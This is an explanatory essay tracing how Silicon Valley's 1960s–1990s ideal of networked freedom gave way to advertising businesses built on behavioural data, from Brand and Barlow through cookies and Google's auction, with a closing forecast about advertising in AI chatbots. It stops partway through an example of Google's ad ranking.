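# How Silicon Valley moved from the ideal of connection to the business of personal data, and what that means for AI

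## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Silicon Valley is a region south of San Francisco and, more loosely, the American technology industry that grew up there. In the 1990s many of its programmers, publishers and investors believed that computer networks would free people by connecting them. By the 2010s two of its largest consumer companies, Google and Facebook, earned most of their money from advertisers, and they used records of what people did online to decide which advertisements to show them. Critics argue that an industry that promised to connect people came to make its money from their personal data, and that the companies now selling AI products are following the same path.

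The argument is older than those products. Sparrow (2014), in *How Silicon Valley Learned to Love Surveillance*, asked how a belief in individual freedom and distrust of government could coexist with mass data collection, and dated the change to the dot-com crash. Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, gives the argument in its present form and describes six phases since 1990 in which an open network became a system for capturing attention and making money from it.

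### Three claims

A reader can accept part of this and reject the rest, so it helps to take the argument apart. It makes three claims:

- The early industry held an ideal of connection.
- Monitoring users came to pay for the industry's largest consumer services.
- AI products inherit the incentives that this created.

The ideal is networked utopianism, the belief that connecting people through computer networks would by itself make them freer and more equal. This is a much stronger belief than enthusiasm for computers, and only what people wrote and did at the time can show that they held it, though memoirs help a little. Weber (2026), in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, remembers a San Francisco full of confidence that the internet would empower people and improve the world. Weber saw the people who talked this way up close as editor of *The Industry Standard*, a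 magazine about the internet business. But internet journalists and their party guests were a small part of the industry, and Weber admits that even they knew they were living in a bubble.

The claim about revenue is better supported, because listed companies publish accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $201.0 billion in 2025, and $196.2 billion of that (97.6 percent) came from advertising (Meta, 2026). Verdict reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $402.8 billion that year. Alphabet stated in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its annual report that more than 70 percent of its revenue came from online advertising.

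These figures establish that advertisers pay, but it is harder to say how much of the money is for monitoring. A company can show a shoe advertisement beside a search for shoes knowing nothing about the person except the search. To show the same advertisement in a feed of holiday photographs, it needs some record of what the person has been doing. The accounts therefore support the claim more strongly for Meta than for Google's search engine.

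The claim about AI is partly a forecast. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, states it most plainly, in response to OpenAI's decision to sell advertisements in its chatbot ChatGPT and charge for them by the click. Marketers can compare the price of a click with what Google or Meta charges. If OpenAI's advertisements do worse, Battelle reasons, the company will have to change its product until they do better, and what people tell the chatbot is the obvious material to use. The reasoning is sound, but how far it applies depends on how much of OpenAI's income comes from advertisers and how much from subscribers and business customers, who want other things.

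In a weaker kind of inheritance, the existing advertising business pays for AI. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, describes advertising that is still growing fast enough to fund one of the technology industry's largest building programmes. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against advertising revenue of $63.1 billion. Spending on that scale gives Meta a reason to want a return from AI, but it doesn't show whether the return will come from advertisers.

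Some of the three claims could be true even if others are false. Advertising could pay for Facebook even if nobody in 1995 had believed in the industry's ideals. The charge that the industry betrayed those ideals depends on the first two claims. The warning about AI depends only on the revenue and some reason to think that the incentives carry over.

### Self-image and business model

A company's self-image is the purpose it claims to have and what its staff believe about their work. Its business model is who pays it, and for what. Much confusion in this debate comes from treating either as evidence of the other.

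Goldman (2018), in *Hard Questions*, describes both the ideal of connection and the business behind it. Goldman, who was Facebook's vice president for advertising, took up the familiar question of whether people who pay nothing for Facebook are themselves the product. Goldman answered that the product was "the ability to connect with the people that matter to you". This may well have been a sincere statement of what Facebook's staff thought they were making, but it doesn't explain who pays. Goldman went on to say that advertisers pay for space.

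A company's self-image can change while its business model stays the same. By October 2026, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was describing the company's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone" in its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Meta still talked about connection, but it now emphasized AI more. Advertising brought in 97.6 percent of revenue that quarter, the same share as in 2025.

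A company can also keep its slogan when it starts selling advertising. Weber recalls that start-ups of the internet era normally had a mission separate from financial success, and that Google kept "don't be evil" as its guiding principle while it built an enormously profitable business.

A company's mission and its source of revenue are independent partly because they depend on different people. The mission is meant for recruits, staff, users and politicians, and a chief executive can easily rewrite it. Revenue depends on customers, and a company that wanted to give up $196 billion of advertising would have to find somebody else to pay. Staff can also see the business as serving the ideal. Goldman argued that a product meant to connect people across continents has to be one that everyone can afford, and that advertising keeps it free. Somebody who accepts that can believe in connection and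 sell advertisements without feeling any contradiction. It is therefore hard to infer a company's source of income from a noble mission statement, or its staff's cynicism from the fact that it sells advertising.

### The terms, by way of a pair of running shoes

Suppose Ana searches for running shoes on her phone, puts a pair in an online shop's basket and decides to wait until payday. That evening, an ad for the same shoes appears on Instagram between two friends' photos.

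*Personal data* is information about a person who can be identified, either directly or by linking the information to other records. Ana's name and email address are personal data. Regulators increasingly take the view that the unique number identifying her phone is too, even if no name is attached to it. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, warned that many companies that thought they held only anonymous data actually held a great deal of personal information, because officials had steadily widened the definition.

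A *behavioural record* is a stored trace of something a person did, such as Ana's search, her visit to a page or her full basket. Some of these records are sent to other companies. Google says that apps using its advertising services send it the app's name and a unique advertising identifier. It says it uses what sites and apps send to run and improve services, measure advertising, guard against fraud and, if the user's settings allow, personalise advertisements. Because one record can be used for all these purposes, it is hard to separate data that a service needs from data that it merely profits from. Critics still make the distinction, and use the term *data extraction* for the second kind. For example, the shop has to remember Ana's basket to sell her the shoes, but it does not have to send that record to Meta.

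*Targeted advertising* is the sale of a chance to reach people whom the seller picks out by what it knows or predicts about them. Goldman set out three ways in which an advertiser could reach somebody like Ana on Facebook:

- Facebook uses what she does on Facebook itself. If she has liked a page about running, a shop can ask for people who like running.
- The shop brings its own list of customers' email addresses. Facebook looks for matching accounts and shows them the advertisement, without telling the shop who matched.
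- The shop places a piece of Facebook's code, the Pixel, on its own site. It can then ask Facebook to reach people who put a pair of shoes in the basket.

The last of these explains Ana's evening. Google's network does much the same on other websites. In its guide to how it makes money, Google describes a site that sells guitar lessons and uses an advertising service to save a cookie, a small file, in a visitor's browser. The site can later pay to show that visitor reminders on other sites. Several advertisers usually want the same slot, and an automatic auction picks the winner just before the page loads.

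*Engagement* means how often and how long people use a product. For a service funded by advertising, every extra minute of use creates more advertising slots to sell and more records of behaviour. In 2025, Meta showed 12 percent more advertisements than in the year before, at an average price 9 percent higher. Together, these increases account for the growth of about 22 percent in its advertising revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). More advertisements can come from more users, longer visits or a more crowded screen, so these figures do not isolate the effect of engagement. Meta nevertheless lists its ability to "retain or increase users and engagement levels", along with its reliance on advertising, among the factors that could make its results differ from its forecasts.

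A *data broker* may also know about Ana's running, although she has never heard of it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, defines data brokers, in a passage quoted by Inside Privacy, as companies whose primary business is to collect personal information from a variety of sources, combine and analyse it, and share the result. A broker might buy a sports retailer's purchase records, add each customer's address and estimated income, and sell the combined records as a list of keen runners. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers and found that they collect and share vast amounts of information about consumers, typically without those consumers' knowledge.

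### Selling access and selling records

Google and Facebook both deny the common claim that they sell their users' data. Google states that it never sells personal information to anyone and that advertisers choose their audience by parameters such as demographics. Meta says in its *United States Regional Privacy Notice* that it does not sell personal information and never will.

They are right on the main point. The shoe shop pays to put an advertisement in front of people who left a basket behind. Afterwards it gets a report, which might show that more women than men responded and that most of them used a phone, but it does not get a list with Ana's name on it. Apart from privacy, Meta has a sound commercial reason to keep the list to itself, because a shop that owned it could reach those people elsewhere and would not need to pay Meta again. A broker, by contrast, sells the record itself,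 so the buyer ends up with a copy.

The charge that Silicon Valley is "reselling social data" therefore doesn't fully fit any company. Meta holds social data, including records of friendships, likes and conversations. The term fits Google less well, because searches and page visits are not social in any ordinary sense. Both companies keep their data and use it to select the people they sell access to. Data brokers do resell data, but their files may contain nothing social.

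The denials are narrower than they sound. Immediately after promising never to sell information, Instagram's *Privacy Policy* lists the kinds of partner with whom the company shares it, including advertisers, users of its analytics services and businesses that trade on its platforms. Advertisers also supply data to the company. Goldman acknowledged that the email addresses they upload may come from a customer's purchase or "from some other data source". A broker can be such a source, so targeted advertising can use data bought from brokers. Advertisers can also infer things about the people who respond. If a shop shows an advertisement only to women in Atlanta who like cycling, it can guess that anyone who clicks through to its site probably fits that description.

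Some critics accept the distinction but still object. According to an essay on the website of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, companies might not hand over user information, but selling access to attention is just as concerning because advertising then drives the companies' decisions. This argument is better than the one about selling data, and it is the one that matters for AI. A chatbot company could keep every conversation to itself and still have reason to shape the chatbot around advertisers' needs. Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" is also aimed at this kind of business. It refers to an economy that turns records of behaviour into predictions and sells them, which a company can do without releasing the records themselves.

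### Which Silicon Valley

Most Silicon Valley companies do not make their money from personal data. Nvidia sells chips, Salesforce sells software to businesses, and Netflix relied on subscriptions for years, adding a cheaper tier with advertisements only in 2022. This variety goes back decades. McNamee (2020), a technology investor who backed Facebook early and later turned against it, describes an industry that began shifting towards the needs of business customers in the 1970s, long before there were consumers online to monitor.

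Targeted web advertising also began partly outside the Valley. DoubleClick, which pioneered the advertising network, was a New York company until Google bought it.

Even Google's parent, Alphabet, is less of an advertising company than it was. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $127.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including $30.7 billion from cloud computing, which rents out computing power and software. Cloud computing's share of revenue rose to 24 percent from about 15 percent a year earlier, driven by business demand for AI. Search brought in $63.4 billion, and *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports $11.2 billion from YouTube advertisements. Together, search and YouTube advertisements made up 58 percent of the total. The claim about revenue therefore applies to a few very large consumer services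 and reveals little about the industry as a whole.

### Outline, 1968 to 2026

- **1968:** Stewart Brand publishes the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which offers tools to the counterculture as a means of personal freedom.
- **1993 to 1996:** The physics laboratory CERN makes the World Wide Web free for anyone to use. In 1995 Barbrook and Cameron, in an essay later reissued in *The Internet Revolution*, name the "Californian Ideology", a blend of countercultural style, free-market economics and faith in technology.
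- **2000 to 2008:** Google begins to sell advertisements beside search results and later buys DoubleClick. Facebook hires Sheryl Sandberg from Google, and she brings the advertising model with her.
- **2014 to 2018:** The FTC reports on data brokers. A run of scandals in 2018 turns criticism of the large internet companies into a mainstream subject, by the dating in *Profit over Privacy*, a history of surveillance advertising.
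- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2026:** In April OpenAI starts to sell advertisements in ChatGPT by the click.

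## How computer networks came to stand for freedom, from the 1960s to 1996

In the early 1960s, most computers belonged to the armed forces, government departments and large companies. Thirty years later, many people expected networks of computers to free them from those institutions. In *From counterculture to cyberculture*, Fred Turner (2006) traces this belief to a group of San Francisco Bay Area journalists and entrepreneurs around Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

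Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford University, came to the subject by accident. He told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, that he had written a book about how Americans remembered the Vietnam War, in which computers were tools of the military. When he moved to California in 1996, he found former hippies celebrating computers in *Wired*, a magazine about digital technology. Baffled, he worked backwards from the magazine and discovered a network of people who had known one another since the 1960s and had never been against technology. By the mid-1990s their optimism had spread well beyond them. Turner's *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* describes a "utopian near consensus" that the internet would level social hierarchies and make work more personal.

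### From cybernetics to the communes

Turner's story begins with Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who worked for the US military during the Second World War. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of how animals, people and machines control themselves by exchanging information. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Wiener thought people did something similar when they adjusted their behaviour to one another's responses. On this view, people and machines can belong to a single information system, and a society can keep itself in order without much command from above.

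Brand discovered Wiener's books in the early 1960s, when he was a soldier who spent his free time among artists. He and his friends imagined an entire society that worked the way Wiener described, Turner told the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman in *The Real Silicon Valley, with Fred Turner*. The idea of a network that governs itself therefore came out of wartime research, before the hippies. Zuckerman pointed out that employers can also use this idea to treat people as interchangeable parts of a system.

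According to Turner, the architect Buckminster Fuller was writing as early as 1941 about a role for the individual, the "comprehensive designer". Fuller thought that industry concentrated resources too much, and that people should "valve" its products down into their own lives and use them for personal growth. Geodesic domes, for example, first housed military radar, and hippies later lived in them on their communes. Fuller patented the dome, though Turner credits an earlier inventor. Fuller was Brand's friend and mentor, and Brand learned from him that people could keep the products of industry while rejecting the institutions that made them.

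This appealed to a particular part of the counterculture. Other historians had told Turner that the counterculture was one movement, whose members marched against the war by day and took LSD by night. Turner came to think that there were two:

- The *New Left* wanted to change politics by doing politics. Its base was Berkeley, and its members marched, organised and formed unions.
- The *New Communalists*, as Turner named them, wanted to leave politics behind and build new communities around a shared consciousness. Their base was San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district.

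From 1966 to 1973, between 750,000 and a million Americans moved to communes, in what Turner calls the largest wave of commune-building in the country's history. Many were young people who rejected the adult world because of the draft, the war and the nuclear arms race. But they had also grown up with cheap cars and stereos and did not want to give them up.

Some of Turner's evidence for the division is anecdotal. When he told Todd Gitlin, a leader of the New Left's main student organisation, that he was writing about Brand, Gitlin answered, "Ugh, that guy." Brand used the same words about Gitlin. These remarks show only that two leaders disliked each other, and many less prominent people may have both marched and taken LSD. Brand's publications are better evidence of the division.

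### The *Whole Earth Catalog* and the people it left out

In 1968, Brand and his wife Lois drove a truck from commune to commune to find out what people needed. Those trips led to the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which opened with the line "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Brand published it twice a year for four years and sold more than a million copies. Readers used it to find out where to get things. They also sent in their own recommendations, which Brand printed with their addresses, so hippies could look up where others around the country lived.

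Turner expected to find farming equipment, but when he counted the types of items, about 80 percent of them were books. One of the books was Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and the other items included a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. Turner concludes that Brand's circle had turned from the material world to information well before any of them had computers. Readers were already getting used to the idea that a person could see and reach a whole community through an information system.

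The 80 percent figure shows that Brand was offering knowledge more than equipment, but it does not prove as much as Turner concludes, because knowledge can also be practical. A commune that could not afford a digger might have bought a manual on digging wells. Turner's conclusion rests more on what some of the books were about, and on the calculator.

Brand also left the reality of the Vietnam War out of the *Catalog*. Turner found an advertisement for used army clothing in a 1969 issue, when American soldiers were dying in large numbers. Having interviewed veterans, he thought that nobody with a feel for the war could have written it. He explains this distance from the war partly by class, because young men could avoid the draft by staying in college, where most of the counterculture came from.

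The communes were narrower than Turner had expected. Almost everyone he interviewed described white, rigidly heterosexual communities controlled by charismatic men. In *Don't Be Evil*, a 2017 interview in the magazine *Logic*, he describes women "in the back having babies" and putting bleach in the water to stop people getting sick. One former member told him it was easier to work with people like yourself.

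Turner thinks the rejection of politics caused much of this. Formal rules let a group argue openly about who gets what and who does the work. Without them, people settle those questions by following whoever has the most charm or confidence. This is plausible, but the communes also recruited from a society that was already segregated and run by men, so it's hard to know how much the missing rules added. Turner also argues that the dream of leaving the body behind for a world of pure information came easily to people who could walk through that society without anyone stopping them.

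### The WELL, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and *Wired*

Nearly all the communes had dissolved by 1973. Many former members stayed in the Bay Area and needed work, and the computer industry was growing around them. Brand began to call computers "the new LSD", hoping they would change people's consciousness where drugs and communes had failed. Programmers benefited too, because Brand brought a glamour they had never had. Turner dates the merger of the two groups to the Hackers' Conference of 1984, where computer people and hippies each took on the other's identity.

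Only some members of the old counterculture went into computing. In 1981 Richard Barbrook, a British scholar who later became one of *Wired*'s best-known critics, met a man in San Francisco who had taken LSD with Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs. Barbrook recalled in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview with Nathan Schneider (2023), that some of the man's friends had gone to Silicon Valley and become very rich. Others had become schoolteachers or community workers, and the two groups had grown apart politically and culturally.

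In 1985, Brand's circle went online. Larry Brilliant, a friend who had a computer network but no clear use for it, suggested putting the *Catalog* on it. Brand instead proposed a place for conversation organised by topic, which they called the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or The WELL. Members communicated in plain text and could not see one another. To Brand's friends, this felt like the community of minds they had tried to build on the communes, where, in Turner's words, "our bodies got in the way".

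Anyone could join The WELL, but fitting in was harder. Outsiders complained that the regulars spoke "Bay Arean". Keeping up took several hours a day, and much of the social life happened at parties in the Bay Area. The WELL was influential more because it gave free accounts to journalists, including John Markoff of *The New York Times*, than because of its size. The journalists enjoyed the conversation and wrote about it. Howard Rheingold, another member, made The WELL the model of a "virtual community" in a book of that name. Many readers therefore learned about online life from people whose experience of it was unusually good.

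Unlike later social networks, the WELL charged its members, though much less than commercial services such as CompuServe did. Business was still part of its appeal. Yap, in *Source*, quotes a passage in which Turner argues that the language of community gave "ideological cover" to a market. Members described the information they swapped as gifts, which let them recognize that it was worth money and ignore that fact at the same time. But the members themselves benefited from the exchange, and no advertisers were involved.

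The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) brought law and politics into the tradition. John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, founded it in 1990 with Mitch Kapor and John Gilmore, both from the computer industry, to defend civil liberties online. The New Communalists had tried to get away from the state, whereas the EFF's founders expected the state to come after them and prepared to resist. They had reason to worry. Boing Boing (2016), a culture website that admires Barlow, describes the Clinton administration's "attack on the Internet and cryptography", the use of codes to keep messages private.

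*Wired* brought these ideas to business readers. Louis Rossetto co-founded the magazine in 1993, and people from The WELL became its core. Turner remembers when every chief executive had to have a copy in the waiting room, whether or not anyone read it. But the magazine also had roots outside the counterculture. Gillespie, in *Louis Rossetto Is Wired for Optimism*, notes that Rossetto co-wrote a *New York Times Magazine* cover story on libertarianism in 1971, as an undergraduate. He dismissed liberalism, conservatism and left-wing radicalism as "bankrupt philosophies", a phrase quoted in Reason's *'We're Creating Our Own Evolutionary Next Step'*. According to an account on boundary 2 online, George Gilder, a writer on technology and free markets, was a mentor to the magazine and its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, in its first few years.

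This second line of descent partly supports a criticism of Turner's history. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Turner gives too much weight to Brand and the West Coast and is selective about the role of government. Federal agencies and universities across the country, not Brand or the readers of his catalogue, did most of the work of building the internet. Turner's history explains why people on the West Coast talked about networks as they did and why journalists repeated what they said, but it is much weaker evidence of what the engineers believed.

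### Barlow's declaration

The best-known statement of the ideal is Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He wrote it in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum, and dated it 8 February 1996. President Bill Clinton had just signed the Telecommunications Act, which included rules against indecent speech online. In the email that introduced the declaration, Barlow complained that a swear word could now cost someone $250,000, and said he had heard senators use worse language in their own cafeteria. He also quoted his "good friend" Rossetto on the lawmakers' ignorance. The text spread rapidly, according to Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace, 20 years*.

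Barlow addresses the "Governments of the Industrial World" and tells them to leave the people of cyberspace alone. He argues that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed, and that the people online never gave theirs. Online identities also "have no bodies", he writes, so nobody can impose order on them by physical coercion. He adds that cyberspace already has its own order, which comes from ethics, enlightened self-interest and unwritten codes, and that its people will write their own social contract.

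The argument about force is the weakest. Barlow accepts that governments will still rule people's bodies, and a government that can arrest people has considerable power over what they type. The argument about consent is better, but it could apply equally to anyone else who sets the rules online.

Barlow brings up commerce in two places. Early on, he tells governments that they did not "create the wealth of our marketplaces", which makes markets one of cyberspace's own successes. Later he attacks "your increasingly obsolete information industries", old businesses such as publishers and record companies, for seeking laws that would let them own speech itself. He puts these businesses on the governments' side and thinks that free copying will soon make them unnecessary.

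He says nothing about companies that might have power over people in cyberspace. He promises a world that anyone can enter without privilege from "economic power", but that promise covers only entry. He does not ask who will own the computers, who could expel a member, or who might keep a record of what members did. His main fear is censorship, and he never mentions the collection of personal data. He tells governments that their legal concepts of property, identity and expression do not apply online. Privacy law relies on some of those concepts, so a company that wanted to collect people's data could have welcomed the same exemption.

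It would be unfair to fault Barlow for not predicting the next twenty years. He was writing a short manifesto on the spot against a particular law, with what he called "characteristic grandiosity", and Google and Facebook did not exist. According to Boing Boing, the declaration has lived on partly as a "straw man". It is still good evidence that he assumed freedom online meant freedom from governments. In 1997 the US Supreme Court, itself part of a government, struck down the rules that had provoked him, the Act's main restrictions on indecent speech online, as unconstitutional.

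### "The Californian Ideology"

By then the ideal had determined critics. Barbrook and a colleague, Andy Cameron, were setting up a master's degree in digital media at the University of Westminster in London. Cameron was annoyed that English people who would never privatise the National Health Service accepted every free-market idea about the internet that they read in *Wired*. This led the two to write *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), which the London magazine *Mute* published that September.

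On 15 May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron argue that, less than thirty years later, the heirs of both sides shared an enthusiasm for computer networks. Those who took after the hippies, like Rheingold, hoped for an "electronic agora", a public square where everybody could speak without censorship and people gave information away. Those who took after Reagan hoped for an electronic marketplace where everyone could become an entrepreneur. These hopes were very different, since the hippies' heirs expected an economy of free giving to replace large corporations. In Barbrook and Cameron's account, Californians believed in both and criticised neither. Hostility to the state held the alliance together, as the left resented the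 government for funding weapons and the right resented it for interfering in markets.

Technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society in a fixed direction whatever people decide, allowed people to avoid choosing. Barbrook and Cameron trace it to Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English who predicted in the 1960s that electronic media would break the power of big business and big government. If machines will bring freedom anyway, people don't need to argue about which kind of freedom they want, or vote on it. Kelly went further and, by their account, equated the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution. This part of the essay comes closest to networked utopianism as it appears in the original documents. A few months later, Barlow called cyberspace "an act of nature", and the investor Marc Andreessen expressed a similar faith in a 2023 manifesto.

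Barbrook and Cameron argue that this mixture appeals to the "virtual class", a term they take from the writers Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein for skilled workers such as programmers, engineers and game developers. Companies cannot easily replace these workers or put them on an assembly line, so they pay them well and let them choose their hours. But their fixed-term contracts offer no job security. These workers dislike being told what to do and have no way of challenging the market that employs them, so an ideology that blames the government for every restriction suits them. This explanation ties the group's beliefs neatly to its working conditions, but Barbrook and Cameron do not test it by asking any members of the group.

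The harshest part of the essay concerns Thomas Jefferson. Kapor and others wanted a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, in which free individuals would speak and trade as equals. In the revised text, Barbrook and Cameron point out that Jefferson, who wanted every American to have at least 50 acres of land, owned nearly 200 slaves, so freedom for some people depended on the forced labour of others. They see something similar in California, where well-paid professionals relied on poorly paid workers, many of them black or Hispanic, who might never be able to afford to go online. Jefferson used a dumb waiter, a small lift for food, to avoid facing the slaves who served him. In their view, the search for artificial intelligence also expresses a wish for servants who will never rebel, though people still have to build and maintain the machines.

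The comparison shows what an ideal of equality among members can leave out, and it fits what Turner later found on the communes. It is much less convincing as an account of why people wanted computer networks. Poor access was a problem of price, and falling prices could ease it, which is not true of slavery. The critic Gary Kamiya was among those who objected to the charge of racism.

Barbrook and Cameron's case about public money rests on firmer facts. They list a long series of government contributions to computing:

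- In 1834, the British government's grant for the Difference Engine, an early mechanical computer, stood at £17,470.
- IBM built its first programmable digital computer after a request from the US Defense Department during the Korean War.
- For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost entirely on federal money.
- California's aerospace and electronics companies lived off military contracts, and the state itself needed public irrigation, roads and universities.

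Amateurs also contributed. Hobbyists invented the personal computer, and students who wanted to play fantasy games together wrote an early program for live online conversation. Barbrook and Cameron conclude that the industry had always been a mixed economy of state, companies and volunteers, and that the question was what kind of mixture to have. This history refutes the claim that entrepreneurs built the internet alone, but a libertarian could still consistently hold the more modest view that governments should pay for early research and then stop intervening.

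### Minitel

Their alternative was Minitel, a French online network. The state-owned telephone company launched it in 1981 and gave free terminals to people who agreed to do without a paper telephone directory. Once enough people had terminals, businesses and community groups had a reason to offer services. Millions of French people booked tickets, flirted and organised politically online years before the web existed. Barbrook saw Minitel on a visit to Paris in 1984, when he and his friends used it to reserve seats on a high-speed train. One friend funded a community radio station with the income from a Minitel discussion forum.

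The radio station illustrates what may be the most important difference between Minitel and the later American internet. Minitel users paid for services through premium telephone lines, so a provider earned money whenever people connected. In his introduction to the 2015 reissue, Barbrook stressed that the French network had managed to charge for all its services, while the American internet always struggled to. A provider with that income does not need advertisers, so it has less reason to build up a record of each user's behaviour. It still has a reason to keep people connected, because the charge grows with time. Critics of Facebook complain about both incentives.

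Minitel is a good counterexample to the claim that only free markets can create a popular network, but it is less persuasive as a model for the 1990s. Barbrook and Cameron admitted in their revised text that the technology was becoming dated. Minitel's terminals were simple, while the internet could draw on the growing power of personal computers. Barbrook later told Schneider that a Europe-wide version might have led the continent to develop differently, but that getting all the national telephone monopolies to work together would have been very difficult.

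### Rossetto's reply and Barbrook's second thoughts

Rossetto answered in *Mute* that the essay showed "a profound ignorance of economics". In a 1996 interview that Barbrook later quoted, he described a new global economy that was "inherently anti-hierarchical and decentralist" and was turning electoral politics into a dead end. If he was right, Barbrook and Cameron were asking governments to take control of something that worked because nobody controlled it. According to the publisher's summary of Barbrook and Cameron, Silicon Valley's boosters called the essay the work of "looney lefties", but Andrew Leonard of the online magazine *Salon* thought it one of the most penetrating critiques of its kind.

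Barbrook has conceded that *Wired* had one very good argument, that the internet was being built on the West Coast. Europeans who objected to Californian ideas were still using Californian software. This argument is a better reply than Rossetto's complaint about economics, but it does not show that the ideas produced the software.

Barbrook told Schneider that he and Cameron did no research in the Bay Area for the essay because they were too busy getting their degree course approved and raising money. They worked from books, magazines and online sources, and he said the hopeful ending about European "digital artisans" was partly meant to attract students. The essay is therefore a close reading of *Wired* and its allies, and should not count as evidence of what most people in Silicon Valley thought. When Schneider asked whether they had got anything wrong, Barbrook said he didn't think so,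 but he thought they had left too much unsaid about the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had made American capitalism look like the only option.

He had more doubts about what criticism can achieve. In his view, ideas follow from economic conditions and do not create them, and his own course gives that view some support. During the dot-com boom, his students read "The Californian Ideology" and still kept leaving for what he called "ludicrously large salaries".

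Barbrook praised Turner for adding detail to a story that he and Cameron had only outlined. Barbrook and Cameron's essay traces *Wired*'s politics to West Coast radicals who lost their battles with the state and drifted to the right. Turner, who rejects the idea that business simply co-opted the counterculture, traces them to New Communalists who, as Barbrook put it, were "never on the left". If Turner is right, the New Communalists had much less to betray, because they had always preferred tools to politics and could accept a company as the supplier of those tools without changing their minds very much.

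### Newt Gingrich on the cover of *Wired*

In August 1995, *Wired* put Newt Gingrich on its cover. He had led the Republicans to victory in the 1994 elections and was now Speaker of the House of Representatives. Schneider (2025) writes in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* that some readers would have found it inexplicable to see the leader of movement conservatism on a magazine for the computer industry, where people wore T-shirts and flip-flops.

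Barbrook and Cameron saw the cover as a sign that the free-market half of the Californian Ideology was winning. In their view, the magazine liked Gingrich's enthusiasm for technology so much that it ignored his plans to cut welfare. Esther Dyson, who conducted the interview, had also worked with Gingrich's advisers Alvin and Heidi Toffler on a manifesto about cyberspace, which Barbrook and Cameron describe as an attempt to win him votes from the virtual class. But even they admit that the magazine's attitude was ambiguous, as the interview's title, "Friend and Foe", suggests.

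*Wired*'s defenders can point out that Gingrich's interest in technology was long-standing rather than an election-year pose. In *Future Tense*, Postrel (1995) recalls first meeting him at the 1983 World Science Fiction Convention, when he was the only member of Congress who thought the convention worth addressing. Rossetto had been a libertarian since 1971 and had no left-wing past to abandon. That explains the editor well enough, but not the former hippies who wrote for him. Turner's history is more helpful in explaining them, because people who had given up on politics in 1968 might not have cared much about a politician's welfare policy if he shared their excitement about computers.

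*Wired* disliked hierarchy but was fond of large companies, and neither libertarianism nor a distaste for politics explains why. In *That old WIRED ideology*, Karpf describes the magazine's interview with John Malone, the head of a large cable television company. Malone promised that his industry would build the consumer internet by 1996 if someone in the government would help by shooting the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated it. The interviewer suggested that he should say he was joking. In Karpf's reading, the magazine made Malone look heroic. His company held local monopolies, but his fight with a regulator seems to have been enough for the magazine to admire him.

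Gingrich's own record fit the story less well. Six months after the cover appeared, Congress passed the Telecommunications Act while he was Speaker of the House, although he had spoken out against its indecency rules. In his email, Barlow blamed Clinton and the Senate and did not mention the House.

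## How records of online behaviour became advertising revenue

When Barlow wrote his declaration in 1996, companies could already use web browsers to track his readers. Netscape, which made the most popular browser of the time, had added cookies two years earlier to make online shopping easier.

### Cookies and advertising networks

Early web servers kept nothing that linked one page request to the next from the same person, so online shops had trouble telling which basket belonged to which customer. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a Netscape programmer, solved the problem with the cookie, a small file that the browser keeps and sends back to the site with every later request. The file often contains only a long number, which the site uses to look up what it has stored about that browser.

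Browsers send a cookie only to the site that saved it, which limits what each site can record, but a single page can contain pieces from several companies' servers. When a newspaper's site showed an advertisement from a network such as DoubleClick, the reader's browser fetched it from DoubleClick's server, which could save its own cookie. The browser then sent that cookie back to DoubleClick whenever it loaded a DoubleClick advertisement on another site, usually with the address of the page. DoubleClick could therefore list the pages that one browser had visited and infer what its owner wanted. Someone who read several pages about mortgages, for example, might be buying a house. Advertisers paid the network to reach such people, and the network gave part of the money to the sites.

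A 1997 technical standard required browser makers to block third-party cookies unless the user allowed them, but Netscape and Microsoft left them on. *Deconstructing Google's excuses on tracking protection*, a reply to Google from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise states that cookies were originally "not supposed to enable third-party tracking".

DoubleClick at first tracked people's browsers without knowing their names. In 1999 it bought Abacus Direct, which held records of what tens of millions of American households had ordered from catalogues. It planned to combine these records with its own, but dropped the plan in March 2000 after a public outcry and an FTC inquiry.

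### Google's auction

Advertisers paid for most early web advertisements per thousand views, much as they paid for space in a magazine. Google's AdWords charged this way when it began in October 2000. GoTo.com, a search company in southern California, was already auctioning positions beside search terms and charging only for clicks. Advertisers liked this because they no longer paid for advertisements that nobody noticed. But GoTo gave the top position to the highest bidder, so a company with a dull advertisement could win it with a high bid and pay almost nothing, because hardly anyone clicked.

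In February 2002 Google also began charging by the click, but it ranked advertisements by the revenue it expected from showing them:

expected revenue per thousand views = 1,000 × bid per click × predicted click rate

Suppose two advertisers want the same slot.

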